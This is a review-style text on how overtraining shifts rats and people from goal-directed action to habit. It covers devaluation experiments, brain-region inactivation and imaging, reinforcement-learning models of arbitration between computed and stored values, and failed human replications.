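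*Habitual responding for alcohol depends upon both AMPA and D2 receptor signaling* describes a closer test, in which researchers blocked fast excitatory signals in the dorsolateral striatum of rats that had worked for alcohol for eight weeks. The rats then pressed less when the alcohol had lost its value, whereas they were insensitive to this loss after an infusion of salt solution. A higher dose gave a borderline result (p = 0.057), which is harder to interpret because that dose also reduced pressing generally.

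### Switching off infralimbic cortex

Two neighbouring areas on the inner surface of the rat's frontal lobe show a similar division. Simon Killcross and Etienne Coutureau (2003) damaged either the upper one, prelimbic cortex, or the lower one, infralimbic cortex, before training. Each rat then learned two responses, each in its own chamber and for a different food. It practised one response for about 20 sessions and 500 rewards, and the other for at most five sessions and 50 rewards. Before each extinction test, the rat spent an hour filling up on one of the foods.

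| Rats | 50 rewards | 500 rewards |
|---|---|---|
| No damage (10 rats) | Sensitive | Insensitive |
| Prelimbic damage (10 rats) | Insensitive | Insensitive |
| Infralimbic damage (7 rats) | Sensitive | Sensitive |

All three groups visited the food tray less when they were full of the food it usually held, so the rats with prelimbic damage had registered the change in value. They didn't adjust their lever pressing to match. The design mixes two causes of habit, long training and interval schedules, because the rats practised the 500-reward response mostly on an interval schedule and the 50-reward response only on ratio schedules after the first few presses. This makes the result in healthy rats weaker evidence about training length, but it doesn't affect the comparison between kinds of damage, since every group had the same schedules.

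This experiment left open whether rats without infralimbic cortex had recovered from a habit or never acquired one. Coutureau and Killcross settled that in a second study the same year. They overtrained rats with intact brains, so that a habit could form normally, and then temporarily inactivated infralimbic cortex for the devaluation test. Rats with a working infralimbic cortex pressed as much for the devalued food as for food they still wanted, whereas rats with the region inactivated pressed less for the devalued food.

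The rats must have learned during training which food a lever produced and remembered it through all the later practice, because silencing a piece of cortex can't teach them this and the test provided no food from which to learn it. General weakness or confusion wouldn't explain the result, because it would reduce pressing regardless of which food the rats had just eaten. Nelson concludes that overtraining suppresses response-outcome associations rather than removing them. It isn't clear how infralimbic cortex does this. It may act on the dorsolateral striatum, but Nelson describes the evidence for a direct connection as rather weak.

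Barker, Glen and colleagues (2018), in *Habitual Behavior Is Mediated by a Shift in Response-Outcome Encoding*, used light to inhibit infralimbic cells in mice at each press. This made habitual mice sensitive again to a change in the relation between pressing and reward. The same cells had carried information about the outcome while the mice were goal-directed, and lost it when pressing became habitual. This fits poorly with the idea that infralimbic cortex simply produces habits.

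Work from Bouton's laboratory further weakens the idea that infralimbic cortex specifically supports habits. Shipman and colleagues trained rats extensively on one response and moderately on another. Inactivating infralimbic cortex reduced only the extensively trained response, as expected, but devaluation tests showed that both were goal-directed. Bouton suggests that the region matters for any well-practised behaviour, whether or not it is a habit.

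Broomer, in *The Role Of Infralimbic Cortex In Switching Between An Instrumental Behavior's Status*, found the opposite of the classic effect. Rats had learned a response that was goal-directed in one chamber and habitual in another, and inactivating infralimbic cortex turned the goal-directed action into a habit. Inactivation had no effect in rats trained only briefly in a single chamber. Broomer proposes that the region helps the animal switch between two conflicting things it has learned. This explanation fits more of the results than the idea that the region is a habit centre, and it requires both things to remain in memory.

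### Recovery after a surprise

An unexpected reward can restore goal-directed control without surgery. In *Unexpected food outcomes can return a habit to goal-directed action*, Bouton, Broomer and colleagues (2020) trained rats extensively on a random interval schedule, with either grain or sucrose pellets as the reward. In the last session, some rats unexpectedly received the other pellet. The experimenters then gave the rats an aversion to the original pellet. Rats that had received only the original pellet in training pressed as much as their controls, but rats that had also received the new one pressed less than theirs.

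Another experiment used a surprise unrelated to the lever. After the habit and any aversion had been established, some rats spent half an hour just before the test eating an unfamiliar kind of pellet in their home cages. These rats pressed less if they had an aversion to the food they used to earn by pressing. Fullness alone can't explain the reduction, since the comparison rats without the aversion had eaten the unfamiliar pellets too. As with the inactivation of infralimbic cortex, the rats could not have learned from the treatment what the lever produced.

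The result may also explain why Bouton and colleagues had difficulty finding habits at all when they devalued the food by letting rats eat their fill of it. The unexpected meal before the devaluation test might have restored goal-directed control, as Watson and colleagues had suspected. But Killcross and Coutureau's healthy rats ate for an hour before their tests and still showed a habit, so a meal doesn't always have this effect.

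Rats can return to goal-directed control without the experimenter intending it. Bouton recounts how Trask and colleagues found out why the extensively trained response in Shipman's experiment was goal-directed. During the last sessions of that training, the rats were also learning a second response in a different chamber. When the researchers left out the second response, or began training it only after training on the first had finished, the first response was a habit. Free pellets in the other chamber were enough to restore goal-directed control, even when the rats had no second response to learn.

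### Recovery after a change of place

In *Contextual Control Of Instrumental Actions And Habits Following Retroactive Interference*, Steinfeld (2019) trained rats briefly in one chamber (A) and then extensively in a second (B) that differed in smell, appearance and feel. After the rats acquired an aversion to the food in both chambers, they pressed out of habit in B, but the same response was sensitive to devaluation when they returned to A.

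To check whether A had reminded the rats of a time when they had pressed for the food, Steinfeld tested other rats in a third chamber, C, where they had never pressed a lever. These rats were also goal-directed, so leaving the chamber where the habit had formed was enough to restore goal-directed control.

In a 2015 experiment by Thrailkill and Bouton that Steinfeld describes, moderately trained rats pressed less in a familiar chamber where they had never been trained than in their training chamber. Devaluation reduced their pressing by the same amount in both. This suggests that the goal-directed part of the behaviour transferred to the second chamber, while the part unaffected by devaluation depended on the training chamber.

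### The comparison with extinction

The same pattern occurs in extinction. If a lever stops delivering food, a rat gradually stops pressing, apparently without unlearning the response. If it learned to press in chamber A and stopped in chamber B, it starts pressing again when it goes back to A, or when it enters a new chamber C where the lever has never worked. Researchers call this renewal. An extinguished response can also come back after a delay or after some free food.

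Researchers usually explain extinction as new learning that inhibits the old learning without deleting it. The inhibition depends on where the animal learned it, while the original learning carries over to other places. Bouton argues that habit formation works the same way. The rat first learns that pressing produces food. Practice then adds a stimulus-response association that inhibits the first association, mainly in the chamber where the rat practiced. Outside that chamber, the first association controls pressing again.

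When rats with a habit underwent extinction in chamber B, their pressing later returned as a habit in the training chamber but as a goal-directed action in chamber C. A theory in which each stage of learning overwrites the last does not obviously explain how the same training could produce both outcomes.

Bouton takes these results as evidence against the Perez and Dickinson model, in which, as he reads it, habit erases knowledge of the action's outcome. In the model's equations, goal-directed strength falls because the correlation between pressing and food declines, not because of the habit. But the model still faces much the same difficulty, because once goal-directed strength is nearly zero, there is nothing left for a surprise or the inactivation of a brain region to reveal.

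The model could perhaps explain the effect of the switched pellets, because a new food might disturb the rat's steady pressing and restore some of the correlation. But an odd meal in the home cage involves no pressing, so it shouldn't change the correlation. Perez and Dickinson could also assume that the animal stores a separate goal-directed strength for each chamber. That would explain why rats recover in A, but not why they recover in C, where they have never earned anything. These results are less of a problem for earlier versions of the two-process theory, which already allowed the two kinds of memory to coexist.

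Bouton suggests that a surprising food may work as a change of context, or may restore the attention that he thinks a habitual response has lost. He counts time, hunger, stress, drug effects and the animal's other behaviour as "context", so almost any recovery could be attributed to a change of context. The explanation therefore needs an independent way to tell when the context has changed. The evidence that the knowledge survives doesn't depend on this part of his account.

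### Habits after amphetamine

The balance can also shift towards habit without extra training. Killcross and Nelson (2006), in *Amphetamine exposure enhances habit formation*, injected rats with amphetamine (2 mg/kg) daily for seven days, then trained them to press a lever for only three sessions. Unlike undrugged rats, these rats were insensitive to devaluation, even though a reacquisition test confirmed that they had an aversion to the food.

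In a second experiment, rats given the injections between training and the test remained goal-directed. So rats given the drug still seem able to use what they have already learned. The drug changes learning itself, probably through dopamine, a chemical messenger that amphetamine releases. *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure* reports that giving a dopamine blocker during training restored sensitivity in rats previously exposed to amphetamine. Disrupting dopamine in the dorsolateral striatum also prevents habits from forming, according to the review *Integrating cortico-limbic-basal ganglia architectures for learning model-based and model-free navigation strategies*.

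The 2006 result might reflect faster habit formation, but amphetamine might instead have left the rats knowing less about what the lever produced, which would look the same after three sessions. Repeated stimulant exposure also doesn't always have this effect. In *A Closer Look at the Effects of Repeated Cocaine Exposure*, rats given cocaine remained sensitive to devaluation when trained with two actions and two foods, conditions that also discourage habits in undrugged rats. *Neither amphetamine nor sub-anesthetic ketamine treatment during adolescence impairs devaluation in rats* found that a somewhat larger dose of amphetamine, given every other day in adolescence, had no lasting effect in adults. The long gap between the drug and the training might explain the difference.

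### What brain imaging adds

The human counterpart of the dorsolateral striatum is the posterior putamen. Its activity rises as people practise a task. Tricomi and colleagues found this rise in an experiment in which overtrained people appeared to form a habit. In *Distributed activity in the human posterior putamen distinguishes goal-directed from habitual control*, Johri, Kluen and colleagues (2026) asked whether activity in this region during learning could predict who would later ignore devaluation.

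Researchers scanned 199 people, 55 of them psychiatric patients, who swiped left or right on a trackball to collect gold or silver coins. Training consisted of 20 blocks of about a minute or less. The researchers then told participants that the piggy bank for one kind of coin was full and gave them 90 seconds to swipe without feedback. Some people swiped almost entirely for the coin that still counted, while others divided their swipes about evenly. The researchers called the second group habitual.

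A computer program that learned from the brain scans of 108 healthy participants classified people as habitual or goal-directed with 63 per cent accuracy, compared with about 51 per cent for guessing. It used the pattern of activity in the left posterior putamen during training, before participants heard about the piggy bank. The researchers then applied the program, unchanged, to 36 new healthy participants. Given one habitual and one goal-directed person from this group, it would correctly identify which was which about 67 per cent of the time (p = 0.044). Among the patients, the figure was 74 per cent. No other region the researchers examined reliably predicted which group a person belonged to.

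This careful study examines how people differ rather than the effects of overtraining. Everyone had the same brief practice on a ratio schedule, which in rats tends to preserve goal-directed control. People who could say afterwards which swipe earned which coin were more likely to be classed as goal-directed (p = 0.003), so some "habitual" participants may have divided their swipes evenly because they never learned which swipe earned which coin. Johri and colleagues excluded people who failed to avoid the worthless coin when they could see it, but that shows only that the others understood the devaluation. The prediction was a little weaker but still held when they adjusted for a range of differences in task performance, personality and background.

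Scans also can't show whether activity in the posterior putamen produces habits or reflects a way of learning that another region controls. Johri and colleagues say that settling this would take brain stimulation or studies of people with damage to the region. In rats, researchers have silenced a region after a habit had formed and seen goal-directed control return, but Johri and colleagues review no comparable experiment in people.

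## Computational explanations of the shift

Overtrained rats seem to keep their knowledge of what the lever does, so a theory of overtraining has to explain why they stop using that knowledge. Since 2005, many explanations have drawn on reinforcement learning, the mathematical study of how an agent can learn from reward which actions to take. An agent under model-based control remembers what each action leads to and, when it has to choose, works out how good that outcome would be, whereas an agent under model-free control remembers only how much reward each action has brought in the past. Many theorists equate model-based control with goal-directed action and model-free control with habit, though the second pairing is more doubtful than the first.

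### Computed values and stored values

Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, describe lever pressing as a series of situations, or states. Pressing takes the rat from a chamber with an empty food tray to one with a pellet in the tray, and going to the tray then gets it the pellet. Under model-based control, the value Q of taking action a in state s is

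Q(s, a) = Σ T(s, a, s′) × V(s′)

T(s, a, s′) is the learned probability that taking action a in state s leads to state s′, and the sum covers every possible s′. V(s′) is the value of being in s′. If s′ is an outcome, such as eating a pellet, V(s′) is what that outcome is worth to the rat now. If more actions lie ahead, V(s′) is the value of the best one, which the rat has to compute in the same way. Researchers call this calculation tree search because it branches out through possible futures.

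A model-free agent keeps one number for each action in each state and changes it only after taking that action:

δ = r + V(s′) − Q(s, a)

new Q(s, a) = Q(s, a) + α × δ

Here r is the reward just received, V(s′) is the highest stored value among the actions available next, and α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. The prediction error, δ, is positive when things go better than the stored value implied and negative when they go worse. Some model-free agents, including many neural networks trained with rewards, store a policy (preferences among actions) alongside or instead of values.

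Suppose every press earns a pellet worth 1, pressing and eating count as a single step, and α is 0.1. After 50 pellets, an experimenter pairs the pellets with illness in another cage, and their worth to the rat falls to 0.

| Moment | Computed value of pressing | Stored value of pressing |
|---|---|---|
| After 50 pellets | 1 | 0.99 |
| After the illness, before any press | 0 | 0.99 |
| After 1 more press | 0 | 0.90 |
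| After 10 more presses | 0 | 0.35 |

The computed value changes at once because the calculation includes the pellet's present worth. The stored value doesn't change in the other cage because the rat can't press there, so there is no prediction error to update it.

In an extinction test, pressing earns nothing for rats with or without the aversion, so its stored value falls equally quickly in both. A purely model-free rat with the aversion would therefore slow down during the test, but no faster than a control rat without it. Once the lever earned pellets again, only the rat with the aversion would keep losing stored value, which matches how Adams's overtrained rats behaved.

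The stored value Q after n pellets is 1 − 0.9^n, which follows the same curve as Hull's habit strength H. But H was the strength of the connection between the chamber and the press, while Q is an estimate of how much reward the press will bring.

### Arbitration by uncertainty

An animal with both kinds of control must settle which to use when they disagree, a problem theorists call arbitration. Daw, Niv and Dayan proposed that each kind of control produces its own estimate of an action's value, and the animal uses the less uncertain one. They define uncertainty as the variance of the animal's beliefs about the true value. A rat that knows for sure that half its presses are rewarded has no uncertainty in this sense, even though it can't predict whether the next press will be rewarded.

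The computed value is uncertain partly because the rat may be wrong about where actions lead or what outcomes are worth. The search also introduces errors, because a large tree has too many branches to explore and the rat has to skip some. Daw and colleagues represent these errors as noise that builds up with every step of the search, and practice doesn't reduce it.

Recalling a stored value adds almost no noise, but stored values take longer to learn. If pressing and going to the tray are separate steps and α is again 0.1, the first pellet raises the stored value of going to the tray from 0 to 0.1 and leaves the value of pressing at 0. The second pellet raises the value of pressing to only 0.01. A model-based rat can connect the press with the pellet as soon as it has seen the pellet follow the press. Neither kind of uncertainty reaches zero, because the task might change and old experience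 gradually becomes irrelevant.

The invented variances below show how the balance shifts. Each step of search adds 0.005.

| Action and training | Variance of stored value | Variance of computed value | Which value the rat uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lever press, 10 pellets | 0.030 | 0.010 + 0.010 = 0.020 | Computed |
| Lever press, 100 pellets | 0.008 | 0.002 + 0.010 = 0.012 | Stored |
| Going to the tray, 100 pellets | 0.008 | 0.002 + 0.005 = 0.007 | Computed |
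| Lever press, 100 pellets split between two levers | 0.018 | 0.005 + 0.010 = 0.015 | Computed |

In the simulations by Daw and colleagues, lever pressing was likewise sensitive to devaluation early in training and insensitive later. Going to the food tray stayed sensitive because it was one step closer to the food. When two actions earned two foods, pressing also stayed sensitive, because the simulated rat had less experience of each action and stored values are more affected by a shortage of data. The evidence from real rats is weaker for the food tray than for the other results, because in the experiment Daw and colleagues used, the effect was significant only when they pooled rats with and without brain damage.

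The model fits the evidence that habits are reversible better than the Perez and Dickinson model does. The rat goes on learning what its actions lead to even while stored values control them, so it can use that knowledge if control shifts back to computed values. Daw and colleagues suggest that infralimbic cortex might help arbitrate between stored and computed values instead of storing habits. They also predict that unexpected changes in a task will favour computed values, because relevant experience becomes scarce. That could explain why a switch of pellets restored goal-directed control in Bouton's rats, but it is less clear why an unusual meal in the home cage would do so.

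The two models also make different predictions about rats that earn a pellet for every press. In the simulations by Daw and colleagues, every completed press and visit to the tray was rewarded, and a habit formed. Under Perez and Dickinson's equations, this can't happen. Some experiments with real rats have found a habit under these conditions, and others haven't. The simulations don't include interval or ratio schedules, so they don't provide an alternative to rate correlation for explaining why the schedule matters.

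The usual explanation of incentive learning is that a rat that is no longer thirsty has to taste a drink to learn its new value. Daw and colleagues propose instead that the taste makes the computed value less uncertain, so that this value controls behavior again. If so, rats whose stored-value system has been disabled should work less for the drink without needing to taste it first, whereas the usual explanation predicts that they would still need the taste.

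The shift to habit depends heavily on the noise in the search. Without it, a value computed by search would be at least as certain as a stored one however long training lasted, so the difference in certainty would never favor habit in the simulated rat.

### Arbitration by time

In *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray object that an animal following this rule never saves any effort, because it has to run the search every time to find out how uncertain the result is. Practice therefore shouldn't make its decisions faster, but practised animals do decide faster. Rats at a junction in a maze often stop and look from one path to the other before choosing, a behaviour that Tolman studied, and they do this much less after extensive training.

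In their own model, the animal searches only when the result is worth the wait. It stores a value for each action together with a measure of how unsure it is of that value. Finding out the true value helps only if it would change the choice, which can happen in two ways:

- the action that looked best turns out to be worse than the runner-up
- an action that looked worse turns out to be better than the apparent best

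The gain is the difference between the two values. Averaging it over everything the true value might be gives what decision theorists call the value of perfect information. If the animal's beliefs about an action follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the stored values of the two actions differ by D, then

expected gain = σ × [φ(D/σ) − (D/σ) × (1 − Φ(D/σ))]

where φ and Φ are the density and cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution. The cost of searching is the reward the animal could have earned in that time, its average reward rate multiplied by the time the search takes. The animal deliberates only if the expected gain is larger than this cost.

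The next table uses invented figures. A search takes half a second, and the rat earns 0.01 pellets a second early in training, 0.02 in the middle and 0.03 late.

| Stage | Stored values of the two actions | σ | Expected gain | Cost | Does the rat deliberate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.3 and 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.076 | 0.005 | Yes |
| Middle | 0.5 and 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.017 | 0.010 | Yes |
| Late | 0.7 and 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.00004 | 0.015 | No |
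| Late, two equally good levers | 0.7 and 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.040 | 0.015 | Yes |

Practice in a stable task reduces the benefit of deliberating by making the rat more certain of each action's value and by moving those values further apart. The rat also forgoes more reward while it deliberates, because a skilled rat earns more per second. Late in training, one action is so clearly better that a more exact estimate of its value would not change the choice. When two levers are equally good, more information could always change the choice, so the rat keeps deliberating.

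Keramati and colleagues simulated training of 40 and 240 rewarded trials. After 40 trials, the simulated animal responded to devaluation immediately, choosing the lever no more often than the alternative. Deliberation stopped after nearly 100 trials, and an animal trained for 240 changed its behaviour only later in the extinction test. Without food, its average reward rate fell, so it gave up less reward by taking time to deliberate. The stored values of the actions also moved closer together, which made deliberation more useful for choosing between them.

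Dezfouli, Lingawi and Balleine (2014), in *Habits as action sequences*, looked for this late recovery in 20 rats that had each earned about 450 drinks of sucrose. Half the rats then acquired an aversion to sucrose. In the first five minutes of the extinction test, the two groups pressed about equally (p = 0.91). In the last five minutes, the rats with the aversion pressed less (p = 0.016), and the effect of devaluation differed between the two halves of the test (p = 0.026). These rats would therefore have been classed as habitual after a five-minute test, but the longer test showed them becoming goal-directed. Dezfouli and colleagues acknowledge that the falling reward rate may not be the reason. The absence of food might also act as a change of context, and Bouton would probably explain the result this way.

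Human reaction times also fit the model. People learning when to touch a screen took longer to start moving while they were working out the rule than once they knew it, but the movement itself took the same time throughout. People also choose more slowly when they have more options, but this effect disappears with enough practice. The model reproduces this pattern, although it predicts that decision time rises linearly with the number of options, whereas people's decision time rises by less with each added option.

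The model assumes that searching gives the animal perfect information. This is reasonable for a rat that has just learned that pellets make it ill, but not for one in its first minutes with a lever. *Hierarchical Action Control* raises the simpler possibility that a habitual response is sometimes finished before goal-directed control has begun. Speed alone would then determine which system controls the response, as experiments that limit people's response time also suggest, and the animal would not need to work out whether searching is worthwhile.

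### Habits without stored values

Stored values explain insensitivity to devaluation, but they explain the results of omission tests less well. In *Habits, action sequences and reinforcement learning*, Dezfouli and Balleine (2012) gave rats either 120 or 360 deliveries of sucrose on interval schedules. The rats given 120 pressed less after filling up on sucrose than after filling up on their usual chow, but the rats given 360 did not. The experimenters then delivered sucrose every ten seconds, with each press postponing delivery by ten seconds. The rats with less training pressed less than rats that got the same sucrose whatever they did, but the rats with more training did not. In both tests, the effect differed significantly between the two amounts of training.

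A model-free rat should have learned to press less, because pressing delays the sucrose it expects, which produces a negative prediction error, and waiting brings sucrose, which produces a positive one. Both errors should be large in a rat that has had a long time to settle its expectations.

One possible solution is that α shrinks when a task stays the same for a long time, so an overtrained rat learns slowly. Dezfouli and Balleine reply that slow learning can't explain the devaluation result, because the extinction test provides no new information about the food. But a model-free theory doesn't need slow learning there, because stored values already explain the result. A better objection is that overtrained rats quickly stop pressing when the lever gives them food they dislike. Slow learning could fit this only if goal-directed control causes the quick change. *Hierarchical Action Control*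 cites some evidence that it does, from experiments in which rats with damage to goal-directed circuits kept pressing for food they wouldn't eat.

Kevin Miller, Amitai Shenhav and Elliot Ludvig took a different approach in *Habits without Values* (2019). In their model, a habit is a tendency to repeat whatever the animal has done before in the same situation. Its strength, H, changes after every choice:

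- for the action the animal took, H rises by α × (1 − H)
- for every other action, H falls by α × H

Neither rule includes reward. Reward affects habit strength only indirectly, because a goal-directed system keeps choosing the rewarded action and so repeats it. This is close to Thorndike's law of exercise without his law of effect. With α at 0.01, an action that the animal always takes reaches a strength of 0.33 after 40 repetitions and 0.91 after 240. Another rule gives habits more weight as they get stronger, and gives goal-directed control more weight when outcomes clearly depend on actions.

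The model can explain why overtrained rats keep pressing during omission. Each press strengthens the habit of pressing, even if it postpones the sucrose. The model also makes the unusual prediction that an animal will form a strong habit if it repeats a poorly rewarded action often enough, whereas a model-free agent would store a low value for that action after any number of repetitions.

Adams's experiments are hard to explain with any theory in which repetition alone builds habits, since the number of presses didn't predict which of his rats became insensitive to devaluation. The tendency to repeat actions might still contribute to habits. *On the Nature and Scope of Habits and Model-Free Control* (Melnikoff, Bargh and Wood, 2021) describes the most common view in psychology as a compromise, in which repetition links a cue to a response and reward affects how quickly the link forms.

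### Habits as action sequences

Dezfouli and Balleine think habits are sequences of actions and should not be treated as single actions. In their theory, practice joins actions into sequences, a process called chunking. The animal considers where a sequence leads when deciding whether to start it, but then carries out the steps without checking the result of each one.

Suppose that pressing a lever turns on a light or a tone equally often. After the light, the best thing to do is visit the food tray. After the tone, the tray holds one drop of juice, but another action would earn two. A rat that always goes straight from the lever to the tray loses a drop half the time, or 0.5 drops per press on average. If it earns 0.2 drops a second and saves half a second by not stopping to decide, it gains only 0.1 drops, so it should keep deciding. If the other action were only 0.1 drops better, the average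 loss would be 0.05 and chunking would pay. In general, a sequence forms when

average loss from not checking < reward rate × time saved

The animal can estimate the loss from the same prediction errors that a model-free agent uses to update its values. It needs a lot of experience to be sure of the estimate, which is why sequences should form late in training. While a sequence is running, the animal doesn't evaluate the individual steps or register prediction errors for them. It can therefore miss a change in what one step produces, as in the omission test.

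Other experiments support the idea that animals carry out learned steps without checking each one. Researchers trained a monkey to push three lit buttons in a fixed order, then changed which button came third. For a trial or two, the monkey still pushed the old third button, although a different one was lit. In another experiment, rats learned to find food in one arm of a T-shaped maze and were then started from the opposite end. Moderately trained rats went to the place where they used to find food, while overtrained rats made the same turn as before and ended up in the wrong arm.

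The theory explains devaluation less naturally. A rat that presses, visits the tray and presses again is repeating a cycle, so practice could join the visit to the next press as well as the press to the visit. In a tray-to-lever sequence, the pellet comes in the middle, where the rat doesn't evaluate it. But a lever-to-tray sequence ends with the pellet, which the rat should evaluate before starting. The explanation works only if the tray-to-lever sequence controls much of the pressing, and the devaluation test doesn't show whether it does.

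In *Exploring the relationship between actions, habits, and automaticity* (2019), Garr and Delamater tested the theory with a sequence they had designed. Rats earned a pellet by pressing the left lever and then the right. Any other pair of presses earned no pellet and led to a five-second wait. One group trained for 20 days and the other for 60, and the final analysis included 55 rats. By the end, the 60-day group made the correct sequence more often and took a more consistent time to start it.

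Both groups still performed fewer correct sequences after an hour of eating the pellets they had been earning than after an hour of eating a different kind. Sixty days of practice had made the sequence more automatic without making it insensitive to devaluation. This is consistent with the theory, because the pellet came at the end of the sequence and the rats should still have considered its value before starting.

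The timing of the presses is harder to reconcile with the theory, which predicts that devaluation will make rats slower to start a sequence but not to finish it. The 20-day rats fitted this prediction. After devaluation, the 60-day rats were not reliably slower to make the first press, but they took longer between the first and the second. Garr and Delamater conclude that goal-directed control moved from the start of the sequence to its end. This conclusion goes a little beyond the evidence, because they tested the effect of devaluation separately in each group, not whether it differed between groups. Still, the slower finish in the 60-day group is the opposite of what the theory predicts for well-practised rats.

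Both levers also slid into the chamber at the start of each trial, giving these rats an obvious cue. With a similar cue, Vandaele and colleagues' rats became insensitive to devaluation when they worked for sucrose solution but not when they filled up on grain pellets. The type of reward may therefore matter as much as the sequence.

### Where the predictions differ

All these theories can explain why a rat with one lever becomes habitual and why a rat choosing between two equally good foods often doesn't, so experimenters need less familiar arrangements to tell the theories apart. Keramati and colleagues set out what three of the theories predict after long training with two levers available together. The last column adds the sequence theory's predictions.

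| What the two levers earn | Rate correlation | Uncertainty | Time | Action sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different foods, equally good | Goal-directed | Goal-directed | Goal-directed | Goal-directed |
| The same food | Habit | Either | Goal-directed | Goal-directed |
| Different foods, one much better | Habit | Goal-directed | Habit | Probably habit |

In the time-based theory, two levers that earn the same food have equal values, so finding out more is always worthwhile. In the sequence theory, a rat that moves between levers doesn't perform its actions in a fixed order, so no sequence forms. If one food is much better, the rat will rarely leave the lever that earns it, and its actions should then settle into a fixed order. In 2011, Keramati and colleagues knew of no experiment on either of the lower two rows. Holland's results from rats with two actions for the same food don't settle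 the question, because the rats never had both actions available at once.

Keramati and colleagues also proposed a maze experiment to distinguish the time-based theory from the uncertainty-based one. A moderately trained rat spends a few trials confined to the arm where it usually finds food, but the food now comes at random or not at all. This makes the rat less sure what it will find there without changing the stored values of turning left or right. If arbitration depends on uncertainty, the rat might switch to its stored response and repeat its old turn when it starts from the opposite end of the maze. If arbitration depends on time, the rat should still head for the same place, because the lower reward rate only reduces how much reward it loses by taking time to deliberate.

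Varying the position of the reward could distinguish model-free control from action sequences. A model-free response should be insensitive to devaluation wherever the reward comes, whereas the sequence theory predicts insensitivity only if the reward falls inside the sequence. The sequence theory also predicts that people will sometimes carry on with the next step even when they can see that it no longer makes sense.

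### The two-step task

Studies of people often measure model-free control with the two-step task, which Daw and colleagues introduced in 2011. In *Actions, Action Sequences and Habits*, Dezfouli and Balleine (2013) used a version in which 15 people each made 270 pairs of choices. A person first pressed one of two keys to reach one of two slot machines. Each key led to its usual machine 70 per cent of the time and to the other 30 per cent. The person then pressed one of the same two keys to play the machine, with either a 70 or a 20 per cent chance of winning money. These chances changed at random during the task.

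The informative trials are those where a key leads to the unusual machine and the person wins. Someone who relies on stored values will probably press the same key on the next trial, because it was rewarded. Someone who uses the structure of the task will press the other key, because it leads to the winning machine more often. People usually show a mixture of both patterns, and researchers often treat the tendency to repeat the rewarded key as a measure of habit.

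Dezfouli and Balleine found the same mixture but explained it without stored values. Suppose someone presses the left key, then the right, and wins. If they have joined the two presses into a sequence, they may repeat both, whichever machine the left key brings up. A model-free agent that repeated the left press would not be expected to favor the right key on a different machine. After a win, people who repeated their first press did tend to repeat the second, even on the other machine. They also made the second press faster when they repeated it than when they switched keys. Models with sequences fitted the choices better than models that combined computed and stored values.

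The experiment was small, and its keys made sequences easy to form. In earlier versions, people chose between symbols that moved from side to side, so they couldn't just repeat a pair of key presses. Morris and Cushman compared the two explanations in *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?*, using another version of the task. According to Melnikoff and colleagues, Morris and Cushman found that both stored values and sequences contributed. A person's model-free score may therefore combine two processes, only one of which is model-free.

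The score also may not measure the same kind of habit as devaluation tests. *Slips of Action and Sequential Decisions* compared the two-step task with a test that counts how often people respond for outcomes that have become worthless. One explanation it considers for the results is that a person's degree of model-free control is not directly related to how readily they form habits. The chances of winning in the two-step task keep changing, so people never finish learning, whereas a habit is supposed to be what remains once learning has finished.

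Overtrained rats keep making a response that has been rewarded over a long period, while a person can get a high model-free score by repeating a key press that was first rewarded only a few seconds earlier. The task also can't be relied on to identify goal-directed choices. Dezfouli and Balleine warn that if one key stays better for long enough, someone who simply prefers that key can appear to be using the task's structure.

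## Attempts to produce habits in people by overtraining

To test whether long practice makes people's actions habitual, experimenters have adapted the procedure Adams used with rats. They train some people briefly and others for longer, devalue one of the rewards, and see who keeps responding for it in an extinction test. In an experiment published in 2009, people trained for longer kept responding for the devalued reward, as Adams's rats had. Several larger experiments have since failed to find this effect.

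### Three days of pressing for snacks

Elizabeth Tricomi, Bernard Balleine and John O'Doherty ran the 2009 experiment with 31 people in a brain scanner. A screen showed abstract patterns called fractals one at a time, for 20 or 40 seconds each. One fractal meant that pressing a particular key could earn M&Ms, another that a different key could earn Fritos (corn chips), and a third that it was time to rest. People could press as often as they liked. A reward became available every ten seconds on average, and a picture of the snack appeared when a press earned one. Participants received snacks to eat afterwards.

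Sixteen people had two eight-minute sessions on a single day. The other fifteen had four sessions a day for three days. The one-day group could earn about 64 rewards and the three-day group about 384, split between the two snacks. These totals are roughly comparable to the 100 and 500 pellets in Adams's experiment. Everyone then ate one of the snacks until it no longer appealed to them, and returned to the keys for three minutes without rewards.

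People with one day of training pressed less for a snack they had just filled up on, while those with three days of training kept pressing for it. This looked like a shift from goal-directed action to habit, produced by practice alone. But the groups had only 15 and 16 people, and small experiments that find an effect often exaggerate its size.

### Five experiments without a training effect

In *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) reported five attempts they had made between 2011 and 2016 to produce habits by overtraining. The last column of the table gives the p-value for the key test of whether longer training changed the effect of devaluation.

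| Experiment | People | Reason to respond | Shorter training | Longer training | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1A, Cambridge | 74 | Avoid a shock | 2 trials per signal | 33 trials per signal | 0.19 |
| 1B, Cambridge | 72 | Avoid a loud noise | 4 trials per signal | 48 or 96 trials per signal | 0.062 |
| 2, Amsterdam | 43 | Earn coins | 32 trials per signal | 160 trials per signal | 0.21 |
| 3A, New York | 64 | Earn M&Ms and Fritos | 2 sessions | 12 sessions | above 0.3 |
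| 3B, Amsterdam | 51 | Earn M&Ms and popcorn | 1 session | 6 sessions | above 0.3 |

In the first experiment, a square on the left or right of the screen signalled a coming shock to the wrist on that side, and participants could cancel the shock by pressing the pedal on the same side. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist, so there was no longer any reason to respond to its signal. Responses to that signal fell by 74 per cent on average, while responses to the other signal fell by 2 per cent. The people with more training responded more to both signals. De Wit and colleagues suspect that two trials were too few for the less-trained group to learn the task properly.

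The second experiment replaced the shocks with an unpleasant noise in one ear, and the squares with fractals in the middle of the screen, so that people couldn't ignore one side. It came closest to a positive result. People with 48 trials per signal were less sensitive to devaluation than people with 4 (p = 0.028), but people with 96 trials, spread over two days, were no less sensitive than those with 4. More training should strengthen a habit, so the difference at 48 trials is more likely to be noise than evidence of a habit.

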